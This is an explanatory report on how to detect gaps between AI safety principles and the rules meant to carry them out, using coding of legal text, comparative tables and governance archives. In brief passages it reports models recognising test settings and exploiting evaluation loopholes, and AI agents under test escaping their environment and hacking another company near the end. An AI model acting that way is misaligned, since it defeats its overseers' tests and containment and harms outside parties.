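# Detecting Gaps Between Stated AI Safety Principles and the Rules That Carry Them Out

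## Principles, rules and the ways they come apart

An AI safety principle is a public statement of what a government or company will protect or do as artificial intelligence develops. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reported that at least 84 public-private initiatives had issued such statements, and that they seemed to have converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice). This did not reassure him, because AI development lacks medicine's common aims, long professional history, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. He also argued that agreement on principles can hide deep political and moral disagreement.

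A principle's effect depends on the text and conduct that implement it. The headline principle is the public statement. The operative rule is the text that sets out who must do what, including the duty, the party who owes it, its scope and the consequence for breach. A gap is a difference between the headline principle and the rule or practice meant to carry it out. The rule or practice can fall short of the principle or go beyond it.

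### Five links from statement to result

Five links connect a statement to a result, and a hypothetical case shows what each one contributes. In this case, a minister announces that "models will be tested before release".

That sentence is the headline principle. It doesn't specify who will run the tests, what they are for, or whether a bad result would stop the release. Listeners will probably assume favorable answers.

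Parliament can create a binding duty by passing an act. A clause that reads "a developer shall test each model before release and keep the results for five years" imposes such a duty. If the clause instead reads "developers may consider testing, as appropriate", the language is discretionary and leaves the decision to the developer. The minister can still truthfully tell reporters that the act deals with testing.

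Definitions and scope determine which people, systems and events the duty covers. The act defines "model" by the computing power used in training, and "release" as sale to the general public. A developer can therefore legally skip the tests for a small system with a dangerous skill, because it doesn't count as a "model", or for a huge one supplied only to banks, because that doesn't count as a "release".

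The act assigns enforcement to an agency with four inspectors and no power to demand test records. The agency's largest fine is smaller than the cost of delaying a launch by a day. The duty is clear, but nobody can detect a breach or impose a fine large enough to deter one.

Practice is what the developer's staff actually do. They run the tests in the last week before launch. The results come in after the press briefing, and the only manager who could stop the launch never reads them.

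Strength at one stage is no evidence of strength at the next. A statute with excellent definitions but no inspectors may change practice less than a loose guideline that engineers believe in. The gap can also benefit the public. For example, the same developer might test models that it uses only inside the company, even though neither the minister nor the act mentioned such models.

### Decoupling

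Sociologists call the gap between official policy and daily work decoupling, a term that goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). The paper argues that society has settled ideas about which departments, professionals and written procedures a proper school, hospital or firm should have. An organisation that adopts these gains legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve its work. But the adopted rules are general while the work is particular, and rules from different sources contradict one another. Enforcing them all strictly would only create a public record of inconsistency, so the formal structure and the work become separated. Managers delegate to professionals and do not look closely, and data on results go missing. Goals also become vague. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and schools aim to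 produce students rather than learning.

Such organisations minimise inspection or make it a formality because it threatens this arrangement. An organisation's own evaluations are therefore likely to be weakest where the gap is widest, which makes gaps harder to find.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, looked for decoupling inside technology companies. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former members of responsible-AI teams. Interviewees reported that colleagues were sympathetic to their work, but that recommendations were hard to push through. The companies organised work around product launches, so a concern that might delay one risked going unaddressed. They also based rewards on metrics, and the benefit of an ethics intervention is hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on.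 The sample calls for some caution because the researchers contacted over 150 people and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule and does not follow it, as when an AI developer promises a test and skips it. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation follows the rule and still misses the goal, as when a developer faithfully runs a test that cannot detect the danger. Bromley and Powell thought the means–ends form had become the more common and more consequential of the two, as outside pressure pushed organisations to bring practice into line with policy. In their account, it leads to ever more complex internal structures, perpetual reform and the diversion of resources from core goals.

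AI testing seems a likely place for staff to follow a rule without achieving its purpose. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a properly conducted test can miss a dangerous capability. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, use the *Challenger* space shuttle, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX to argue that an organisation can fully comply with its safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. All three cases ended in disaster, so they show that this happens but not how often.

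Getting firms to follow rules more closely may widen the gap between the rules and their goals. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, makes this argument about voluntary sustainability standards, such as the labels on timber and fish, where outsiders struggle to see what firms do or to trace its effects. Standard-setters respond with concrete, uniform rules and strong incentives, which catch firms that adopt the label for show. But the same rules suit varied local conditions poorly and leave firms little room for judgement, so compliance rises while the standard may do less to achieve its goal. His argument is conceptual, but anyone who writes a fixed list of AI tests faces the same trade-off.

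Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, objected to using one label for policies adopted for show and policies that are ineffective. They argued that the first are a way of keeping legitimacy, the second are a technical problem, and the remedies differ. They seem right about the remedies, and the two problems also need different methods of detection. Comparing a company's conduct with its rules will reveal a skipped test, but identifying a useless test requires a study of outcomes.

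### Obligation, precision and delegation

Decoupling concerns conduct. For grading the text of a rule, the standard tool comes from international relations. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, proposed three scales. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is the degree to which it defines, without ambiguity, the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids. Delegation is the degree to which the parties have given outsiders, such as courts or agencies, authority to interpret and apply the rule, resolve disputes and possibly make further rules. Abbott and colleagues supplied indicators for each scale, with delegation in two parts:

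| Scale | Strongest form | Weakest form |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Unconditional duty, in language that shows intent to be legally bound | Explicit denial of any such intent |
| Precision | Only narrow questions of interpretation remain | Nobody can determine whether conduct complies |
| Delegation: disputes | Courts that issue binding decisions | Pure political bargaining |
| Delegation: rule-making | Binding regulations with central enforcement | A forum for negotiations |

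Each scale can vary independently of the others. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances is binding and precise but delegates little. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is moderately precise and explicitly non-binding. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, is binding but vague, yet it works as hard law because courts have set precedents for what its phrases mean. Vagueness therefore does the most damage when no outsider has the authority to interpret a norm. Abbott and colleagues observed that in such cases the actors whose conduct the norm should govern mostly interpret it themselves.

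"The Concept of Legalization" deliberately leaves compliance out of its definition, because including it would make it impossible to ask whether harder law increases compliance. The definition also leaves out stringency, so a rule can be binding, precise and subject to a court and still demand very little.

### The instruments that recur

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and scores all 16. The preamble to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says companies must establish that a product is safe before releasing it to the public. The corresponding commitment is to red-teaming,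 in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its flaws. A scope clause limited commitments about particular models to those more powerful than any already on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a new model only as good as GPT-4 was not covered. In September 2023 the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Nobody was assigned to monitor compliance, and the White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

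The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul ("frontier" refers to the most capable current models). Sixteen companies signed, from the US, China and the United Arab Emirates among other places, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, to explain how they would stay within them, and not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. They also promised to publish safety frameworks, according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. The commitments are more specific than the White House text and equally voluntary.

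A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. Its main component is the trigger, a rule that requires the company to apply a named safeguard if a model meets a stated condition, usually a dangerous capability that shows up in testing. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a document in 2025. The company writes the rule, applies it and can rewrite it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that the developer picks the risk categories, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards sufficient, and so decides on society's behalf which risks are tolerable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that when one laboratory weakens its standards, its rivals have a market incentive to follow. Neither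 argument proves that any given framework is weak, but both suggest that a voluntary framework lasts only as long as the company wants it to.

California has since given these documents legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* identifies it as the first US state statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, and the state's Attorney General enforces civil penalties for non-compliance. Anthropic (2025), which endorsed the bill, also lists among its requirements transparency reports before the deployment of powerful new models, reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers.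 The statute's definitions, including a computing-power threshold, determine which developers and models it covers. It is an odd mixture on Abbott and colleagues' scales, because obligation is high but the company drafts much of the rule it must obey. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the design as a way to gather evidence while the technology develops. The state trusts companies to devise their own risk practices and gives government bodies power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks.

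The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a general and binding law on artificial intelligence. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from such models. A separate Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, sets out practices for doing so. Bengio and colleagues treat the Code as an aid to compliance. Companies must obey the Act but may decline to sign the Code, which contains much of the practical detail.

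### Why a gap need not be bad faith

Some gaps are hypocrisy. Many have duller causes.

Principles are written in general terms so that many parties can sign them. Abbott and colleagues held that vagueness in treaties is usually a deliberate choice under political constraints, not a failure of drafting. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, likewise found that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements to strict ones. The White House commitments fit this pattern, but their generality had a drawback. Wang and colleagues point out that the same text went to companies with very different businesses, so firms that largely do not develop models promised to protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

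Technical details also go out of date. The examples in the White House scope clause were the best models of mid-2023, and most readers would now need some of them explained. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but warned that the bill's threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training might miss some powerful models, and asked that regulators have the power to update the rules. A legislature that expects its numbers to go out of date has good reason to keep them out of its headline statement.

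Or the legislature may leave the rules to regulators. A thin statute can be unfinished rather than empty, in which case grading it on the day it passes misses the rules added later. The competition articles of the Treaty of Rome, for example, were mostly imprecise, and European courts and officials turned them into a rich body of law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list questions that California still has to settle in implementation, including how detailed frameworks should be and how to triage incident information.

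Inside companies, too, intent is a poor guide to whether practice matches stated policy. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without firmwide coordination, the gap could be deliberate or could emerge without anyone intending it. Meyer and Rowan called the good faith that ceremony generates "in no way fraudulent", since committed staff work hard behind the scenes to make things function.

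An apparent gap may not exist. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight White House commitments obliged companies to publish anything about their models. A company may therefore protect its model weights well and have sound security reasons for not disclosing how. A real gap may also close. Haack and Schoeneborn describe "aspirational talk", in which managers publicly promise to do better and critics can then hold them to it. The principle itself can also change. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), based on 14 interviews with people who work on AI systems against human trafficking, examines how ideas of responsible action form through practice, as well as whether principles reach it.

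Finally, practice can be stricter than the words. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally drive at 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean ten below normal. They would drive at 40 under the vague sign, while a precise limit of 55 would not slow them. For most rules, however, Abbott and colleagues say that generality gives people room to interpret in their own favour. In AI, the most likely cases of stricter practice are companies that test more than any law requires. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Anthropic was describing its own conduct, and a company with such practices gains when the law imposes them on competitors. But if the claim is accurate, these companies did more than the law required for some years, and a method that counts only shortfalls would have missed this.

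## Coding legal text for binding duties

Whether a law carries out a principle depends partly on its wording, and two people who read the same statute often disagree. Researchers limit the disagreement by coding the text. They break it into small units, label each one from a fixed list, and publish the list and its instructions as a codebook. Abbott and colleagues' scales can grade a whole instrument for obligation, precision and delegation, while coding records whether each sentence imposes a duty.

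The analyst starts with a principle, such as the White House's position that companies must establish a product's safety before release, and lists what would have to happen to fulfill it. Someone would have to assess the model's dangers before release, and someone outside the company would have to check the assessment. The company would have to withhold a model that failed, the public would have to see the grounds for the decision, and a company that skipped a step would have to face a consequence. The analyst then looks in the law for a provision that matches each of these elements.

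It is better to write the list of elements before reading the statute, because a reader who starts from the statute tends to conclude that the principle meant whatever the statute contains. The list still depends on judgement. Someone who thinks outside checks are pointless will leave them out, and the same law will then score better. Analysts should therefore publish the list so that readers can tell whether a good score came from the law or from the choice of elements.

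### A grammar for rules

A provision can deal with the right topic and oblige nobody, so the analyst also needs a test for what counts as a duty. A widely used one comes from Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), who treated rules, norms and shared strategies as sentences with a common syntax. The syntax has five slots, which go by the initials ADICO:

- **Attributes:** the people or organisations to whom the statement applies.
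- **Deontic:** whether they must, must not or may do something.
- **Aim:** the act or outcome in question.
- **Conditions:** when, where and how the statement applies.
- **Or else:** the sanction for a breach.

*What is an institution?*, a short explainer, illustrates the slots with a village rule: all villagers (attributes) must not (deontic) let their animals trample the irrigation channels (aim) during harvest season (conditions), or face a fine (or else).

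Crawford and Ostrom sort statements by which slots they fill. A rule fills all five, and a norm lacks the "or else". A shared strategy also lacks the deontic, as when colleagues tend to meet on Tuesdays. The distinction between a rule and a norm is the important one for a study of binding duties. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a later paper with nearly the same title as theirs, questions that distinction, arguing that one can always assume some "or else" except in routine behaviour. A company that breaks a public promise may get bad press, for example. Coders can avoid the problem by recording only the sanctions that some legal text provides and noting informal pressure separately.

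Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues were the first to code legislation with this grammar. They applied it to two pieces of US legislation and argued that it is a reliable way to collect and analyse data from legislation, but reported difficulties in using it. Later coders added a slot for the object, the thing or person that the action affects, because a duty to "publish" is unclear without knowing what the company has to publish.

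### One duty and one promise

The table below codes a paraphrase of the central duty in California's SB 53 alongside a phrase from the White House commitments, in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

| Slot | SB 53 | White House phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | A large frontier developer | The companies that signed |
| Deontic | Must | "Commit generally": a promise, with no "must" |
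| Aim and object | Write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework | "Empowering trust and safety teams" |
| Conditions | From 1 January 2026, while the developer is above the statute's thresholds | Empty |
| Or else | Civil penalties, which the Attorney General enforces | Empty |

SB 53 fills every slot in the grammar, although its definitions exclude some developers and models. A careful coder would record the duty to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework as four statements, since only the last two acts govern what staff do, and a company could publish a framework and then ignore it. A coder using the grammar would find the rule complete whether the company's framework is strict or empty, so the framework's wording needs separate coding.

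The White House phrase has no conditions, and it isn't a rule because it has no sanction. Coders could disagree about whether it has a deontic. The phrase is a norm if "commit" counts as an obligation that the companies place on themselves, and a shared strategy if it doesn't.

"Empowering" is a verb, so it fills the grammar's slot for the aim, but nobody could observe whether a company had done it. It might mean more staff, a veto over launches or an invitation to a meeting. An analyst of binding duties therefore also has to ask what a breach of each statement would look like. If there is no answer, the coder should mark the aim as unverifiable, even though the slot is filled.

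An empty conditions field can also mislead. Under a common coding convention, a statement without conditions applies at all times and in all circumstances. A vague promise with no conditions then looks broader in scope than a statute that covers only developers above a threshold, so scoring scope from that field alone would rank the two texts the wrong way round.

The meaning of "may" depends on the actor. In *The Artificial Intelligence Act*, a paper on the draft EU law, Araszkiewicz, Nalepa and Pałosz apply the work of the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who distinguished duties, rights and powers and mapped the relations between them. A developer that "may" publish its test results has permission to do so and can choose not to, while a regulator that "may" impose a fine has a power over the developer. A coder who counts every "may" as discretionary language will therefore give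 a law a lower score for granting its enforcer authority. Araszkiewicz and colleagues add that legal provisions are typically ambiguous about which of these positions they create, so a coder often has to work it out from the surrounding provisions.

### A principle-by-provision table

Using the elements and the grammar, the analyst can build a table with one row for each element and one column for each law. The example below takes the principle that a product should be safe before release and applies it to California's SB 53, the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, and the 2024 Seoul commitments. The entries for California and the EU rely mainly on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Seoul entries come from the text of the commitments published by the UK government.

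| Element | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer assesses risk | Duty | Duty in the Act, detail in the Code | Promise, including before deployment |
| Outsider checks the assessment | No duty; developer discloses whether it used an outsider | Optional in the Act; required of Code signatories, with two exceptions | "As appropriate" |
| Unsafe model stays unreleased | Only if the developer's own framework requires it | Duty to mitigate, with no specific measure in the Act | Promise not to deploy if mitigation can't keep risk below the threshold |
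| Public sees the grounds | Duty to publish, with redactions | Code signatories publish, with redactions | Promise, with an exception for sensitive commercial information |
| Breach has a consequence | Civil penalties | Fines under the Act | Empty |

No column has a firm duty in every row. The Seoul commitments have the strictest language on unsafe models but no entry in the row for consequences. SB 53 has penalties but leaves the decision to release with the developer. A single overall score would hide that the two texts fall short of the same principle in different places.

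Each cell should hold the operative words and their location, because a tick is too crude. California and Illinois would both get a tick under "outsider checks the assessment", although California only requires the developer to disclose whether it used an evaluator, while Illinois's S.B. 315 makes outside evaluation mandatory. Incident reporting has the same problem. CSIS found reporting provisions in most of the laws and bills it compared, but Michigan's bill lets the developer decide whether and how to report, so in the grammar's terms the provision has an aim but no "must".

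The table also needs the date of the version coded, because legislators add and remove clauses during drafting. California amended SB 53 in July 2025 to add a duty to retain an outside evaluator, then took it out of the final text. New York removed a similar duty from the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. An analyst who worked from a draft that still contained the duty would report a requirement that never became law.

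The obligations in the Seoul text also weaken as its wording becomes more precise, a pattern that only sentence-level coding reveals. The broad promises use "will", as in the promise to assess risks, while the sentences that specify how mostly use "should", and "as appropriate" appears four times. For example, companies "will" set thresholds for intolerable risk, but those thresholds "should" have input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate".

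### Recitals, cross-references and standards yet to come

Many laws open with paragraphs about their purpose. In EU law these are called recitals, and the AI Act has 180 of them before its 113 articles. American bills often contain "findings of Congress". Courts may use such passages to interpret a law, but the passages don't create duties by themselves, so analysts usually leave them out of the count of duties. It is still useful to record them in a separate column, because drafters state their principles there. If drafters promise a protection in a recital and no article provides it, there is a gap between principle and rule within the same law.

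Cross-references cause a different error. Drafters usually put penalties in a separate section, often many pages after the duties. A coder who reads each sentence alone will find no "or else" in most duties and will classify a statute with tough penalties as a collection of norms. Exceptions and definitions can also be in other sections. The coder can correct for this by following each reference, filling the slot from the other section and recording where the words came from, which is tedious but simple.

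Some provisions impose a duty but leave its content to be written later. Araszkiewicz and colleagues observed that many obligations in the draft EU Act required conformity with standards that nobody had written. The final Act still leaves some content to other documents. CSIS counts four obligations on developers of the most capable models (evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity) and notes that the Act gives no specific compliance measures for them. Those measures are in the Code. An analyst can code such a provision as "duty present, content pending", with a date to recheck it. Coding it as a full duty overstates what the law requires, and coding it as empty ignores that the law delegates authority to fill in the content.

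Open-ended adjectives raise a milder version of the problem. Under the draft Act, instructions for a high-risk system had to be concise, complete, correct, clear, relevant, accessible and comprehensible to users. That one duty has seven criteria, and whether each is met depends on the case. Another draft article limited the duty to test to what the system's intended purpose requires. A coder should record that limit with the duty, because a developer's lawyers will read the two together.

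### Comparing many laws

Making a table like the one above takes days for three instruments. Researchers use larger collections and coarser codes to see which duties are common and which are missing across a whole field.

The main collection is AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) run with colleagues at Purdue University. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues describe its methods in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. Screeners admit laws, regulations, standards and similar documents only if they directly and substantively address AI, so a mention in a findings clause is not enough. They split large packages, such as the annual US defence authorisation act, into separate records. An annotator then reads each document and decides which of 77 codes apply, using only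 the operative text, and another annotator reviews the result. The codes fall into five groups: risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance, and the sectors in which people use AI.

Two separate pairs of annotators coded the same 21 documents, and their agreement was good on average, at 0.83 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect. Agreement on individual codes ranged from 0.43 to 1, so anyone relying on a single code should check the figure for that code.

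AGORA's main weakness for studying gaps is in its definitions. The code for "evaluation" covers "requiring, encouraging, etc." the systematic evaluation of AI systems, so a law that compels testing and a law that recommends it get the same label. The codes for compliance incentives, such as fines, come closest to identifying binding duties. But at launch the codes applied to whole documents, so a long act could carry both the "evaluation" code and a code for fines even if the fine punished something else. AGORA is therefore useful for finding laws about testing, but a researcher still has to read each one to learn whom it binds.

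AGORA's status labels also fit some documents badly. Its record of the Seoul commitments lists them as "proposed" and not yet enacted, but they were final when the companies made them, and nobody planned to enact them. A filter for proposed measures would therefore mix voluntary pledges with draft statutes.

AGORA's screeners exclude general laws on civil rights, securities or negligence, even though these apply to AI too, because the list would never end. Coverage also leans heavily towards the United States. In July 2024, 140 of AGORA's 168 fully annotated records were US federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. The collection has grown a great deal since, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) reached version 1.30.0 in June. But most of the documents that the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* drew from it in March 2026 were still American.

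Other collections are uneven in similar ways. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) assembled 242 documents from 68 jurisdictions, 45 of which supplied only one document each. Four North American jurisdictions supplied 95 documents and eleven African ones supplied 13, so a count of duties by region would mostly measure which governments publish formal AI documents. For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), Schwab, Machado and colleagues asked other people to verify the findings for each jurisdiction, which reduced the risk of misreading unfamiliar law.

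Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, show that even coarse codes can help separate documents that only mention a risk from those that describe measures or obligations. They took 684 US federal documents from AGORA and used scores that a language model had given each document for 24 kinds of risk and 14 economic sectors. A score of 1 means no mention, 2 means a brief mention without specific governance measures, and 3, or "good coverage", requires an explicit description of measures or obligations. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it scored a 3, so a simple count of mentions would have made the coverage look much deeper.

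They then compared coverage with the views of 272 experts on how vulnerable each sector is. For each pair of a risk and a sector, the gap is

gap = v − √(s × d)

Here v is the experts' rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, s is the proportion of documents on that risk that also mention the sector, and d is the proportion of those documents that cover the sector well, with a minimum of 0.1. Suppose experts rate a sector 4 out of 5, which gives v = 0.75, and a quarter of the documents on some risk mention it. If none of those documents cover it well, the gap is 0.75 − √(0.25 × 0.1), or about 0.59. If all of them do, the gap falls to 0.25. Multiplying s by d before taking the square root widens the gap for a sector that many documents mention but few cover well.

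Finance and healthcare received little coverage relative to their vulnerability, while public administration and national security received a lot. Hung and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of weak regulation. The gap between vulnerability and coverage is positive for most pairs because of how it is calculated, so it can only be used to rank sectors. The archive also includes bills that never passed and excludes general financial and medical law. Congress may have written less about AI in finance and healthcare because those sectors already have so much older law.

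A comparison of fewer texts can use better questions. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) covers five instruments: the EU AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, Canada's AI and Data Act, China's interim measures on generative AI, and Brazil's AI bill. The researchers kept only features that appeared in every text and that a coder could assess without much discretion, then refined the list with regulators and independent experts. The final list has eleven features, including adoption status, the sectors covered, enforcement mechanisms, sanctions, consultation, and whether the rules apply before or after harm occurs. The EU, Canada and Brazil lean towards broad laws that sort uses by risk or impact. The United States has relied on sector-specific law, and China falls somewhere in between.

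The taxonomy separates binding regulation from voluntary guidance because people who hear "regulation" may think they are protected. The UK government's "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", for example, contained no legally binding requirements. Whether a text is binding can also change quickly. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, Canada's bill stalled, and Brazil's was still before its lower house when the researchers wrote, so three of the five texts in the sample were not binding. The adoption-status field records this, but a reader who looks only at the rows on sanctions would miss it.

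Consultation and enforcement budgets were harder for the researchers to assess because the statute does not contain that information. For Canada, they could report that 216 of the 253 stakeholders consulted came from business, a figure taken from an outside analysis of meeting records.

CSIS compared nine frameworks up to June 2026: six state bills or laws, the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine include the same four measures: developers write a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks, and take steps to reduce those risks. The nine differ in which developers, models, and risks they cover, and in how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

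The nine texts agree, but only SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act are binding statutes. Of the other three state texts, California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, and the Michigan and Massachusetts bills were still under discussion. The Code and the Seoul commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic's text is a company's proposal to legislators. The nine are also not independent of each other. CSIS attributes their convergence to the same companies, experts and civil society groups taking part in parallel processes, which makes it weaker evidence of a consensus than if governments had reached similar texts separately.

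### Counting words

Software can process thousands of pages in seconds, and the simplest kind counts words. In *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*, Nizza (2025) used a score called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) to compare the EU AI Act with four executive orders on AI that President Trump issued in 2025. The score multiplies how often a word appears in one text by a factor that shrinks as the word appears in more of the compared texts, so a word scores high if it is common in one text and absent from the others.

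Many of the results fit what a lawyer would expect. "High-risk", "provider", "conformity" and "compliance" stood out in the EU Act, and "national", "promote" and "support" in the American orders. The result for "shall", the classic word of legal obligation, was unexpected. It scored 0.71 in the orders, the highest value in the comparison, and only 0.36 in the EU Act. This difference alone does not show that the orders bind more tightly.

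Nizza explains the result by the function of "shall", which in an executive order mostly expresses the president's authority to direct his own administration. The EU Act uses the word less and often places obligations in definitions, technical requirements and linked articles. In the grammar's terms, the attribute of a typical American "shall" is an agency or an official. Nizza also observes that the orders lack terms for binding obligations on private companies.

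The scoring method may exaggerate the contrast. With only two texts, the factor that adjusts for shared words is of little use. The textbook formula gives a word found in both texts a score of zero. The software library that Nizza used adds one to the factor by default, so a shared word keeps its raw frequency, and it then scales each text's scores to a common length. If he kept those defaults, the score for "shall" depends on how often it appears relative to the other frequent words in the same text. The EU Act is long and repeats a large technical vocabulary, which lowers the score for "shall" even though the Act may contain far more duties.

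Counting words can badly misjudge how binding a legal text is, as two invented provisions show. The first reads, "The state shall promote AI safety. Developers should value safety and may publish safety plans as appropriate." The second reads, "A developer that releases an untested model is liable to a fine of $1 million." The first uses "safety" three times and "shall" once, and the second uses neither word, so a word count would rank the first higher on safety and on obligation. Analyzing the grammar reverses that ranking. The only "shall" in the first provision binds the state to promote something, and developers receive only a recommendation and a permission. The second provision names the developer, forbids an act that anyone can verify, and attaches a penalty.

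Counting safety terms can rank a law that talks about safety but binds nobody above one that imposes strict duties and barely mentions safety. Drafters don't have to intend this, since politicians who want credit for a principle will repeat its vocabulary, while a tight prohibition often needs very few words. Word counts are still useful for finding passages to read, and a sudden change in vocabulary between drafts is a good reason to look closer.

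### Language models as coders

Language models can do more, because they can try to identify who owes what to whom. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to turn statutory text into computer code that represents actors, actions, conditions and references. This improved extraction, but the model still missed references to other provisions or linked them wrongly, and it overlooked dependent clauses that contained conditions and exceptions. It also flattened the hierarchy of sections and sometimes misjudged what type of rule a sentence expressed. A list of duties with these errors can look complete but misstate their scope.

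*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) compares a model's labels with human ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, labelled items under three regulations: the transparency article of the EU AI Act, an article of the EU's data protection law, and a US securities rule. Each label recorded whether an obligation was met, unmet or inapplicable. Three human annotators labelled a sample of 75 items, and the model differed from the most common human answer on 18 of them. On 12 of those 18, a human labelled the obligation inapplicable while the model labelled it unmet.

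This one-directional bias matters for gap studies because a model that stretches a law's scope will find duties for people the law doesn't bind, making the law look more protective than it is. A written rubric improved agreement among the human annotators more than their agreement with the model. On the 35 contested items, pairs of annotators reached a kappa of 0.73 to 0.91, where kappa corrects for chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators and the model reached 0.57 to 0.61. Even after the rubric, all three humans rejected the model's label on five of the 75 items (6.7%). These figures come from applying known rules to cases, which is close to duty extraction but isn't the same task.

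High agreement among several models does not show that their coding is accurate, since models tend to agree with each other. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) studied written instructions to AI coding tools, which aren't law but also contain requirements, permissions and conditions. When three Claude models coded statements that humans had coded for an earlier study, the models' agreement with one another was 0.67 to 0.80 on kappa, but their agreement with the human coders was only 0.46 to 0.52.

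The same study found that models are much better at splitting text into statements than at classifying them. A human reviewer checked 60 extracted statements and accepted the boundaries of 92% and the restatements of 93%. The researchers cautioned that this doesn't validate the categories the models assigned afterwards. These results suggest that in legal coding, a model could split a statute into statements and propose the actor and act in each, while people decide whether the statement binds anyone.

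Large mapping projects have gone further than this on thin evidence. CSET and the MIT AI Risk Initiative compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify more than 950 AGORA documents. By April 2026 the map covered over 1,000 documents. The Initiative reports that many of them address security vulnerabilities, governance failure and robustness, while few address multi-agent risks, the concentration of power or environmental harm. These broad topic counts are probably still useful even with a fair number of classification errors. The depth figures for federal documents are more sensitive to errors because they depend on a finer judgement, distinguishing a brief mention from good coverage. The Initiative describes its patterns as indicative. It is still running a systematic validation study and uses spot checks to catch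 misclassified documents.

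## Testing definitions, thresholds and exemptions

SB 53 requires AI developers above a certain size to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The duty names an actor, uses "shall" and, for the largest companies, carries a penalty, so a coder would score it highly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked another company. California said the event did not meet the law's reporting threshold, so the weakness was in the definition of "critical safety incident".

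A duty applies only to cases that meet every condition in its definitions, so limits compound. Suppose a law on reporting accidents covers half the developers in a field, a fifth of their models and a tenth of the events that most people would call accidents. If those limits were independent, the law would cover 1% of accidents (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1). In practice, the biggest companies also train the biggest models, so the limits overlap and coverage would be higher. But the wording of the duty and the press release would be the same whether the law covered 1% of accidents or 100%.

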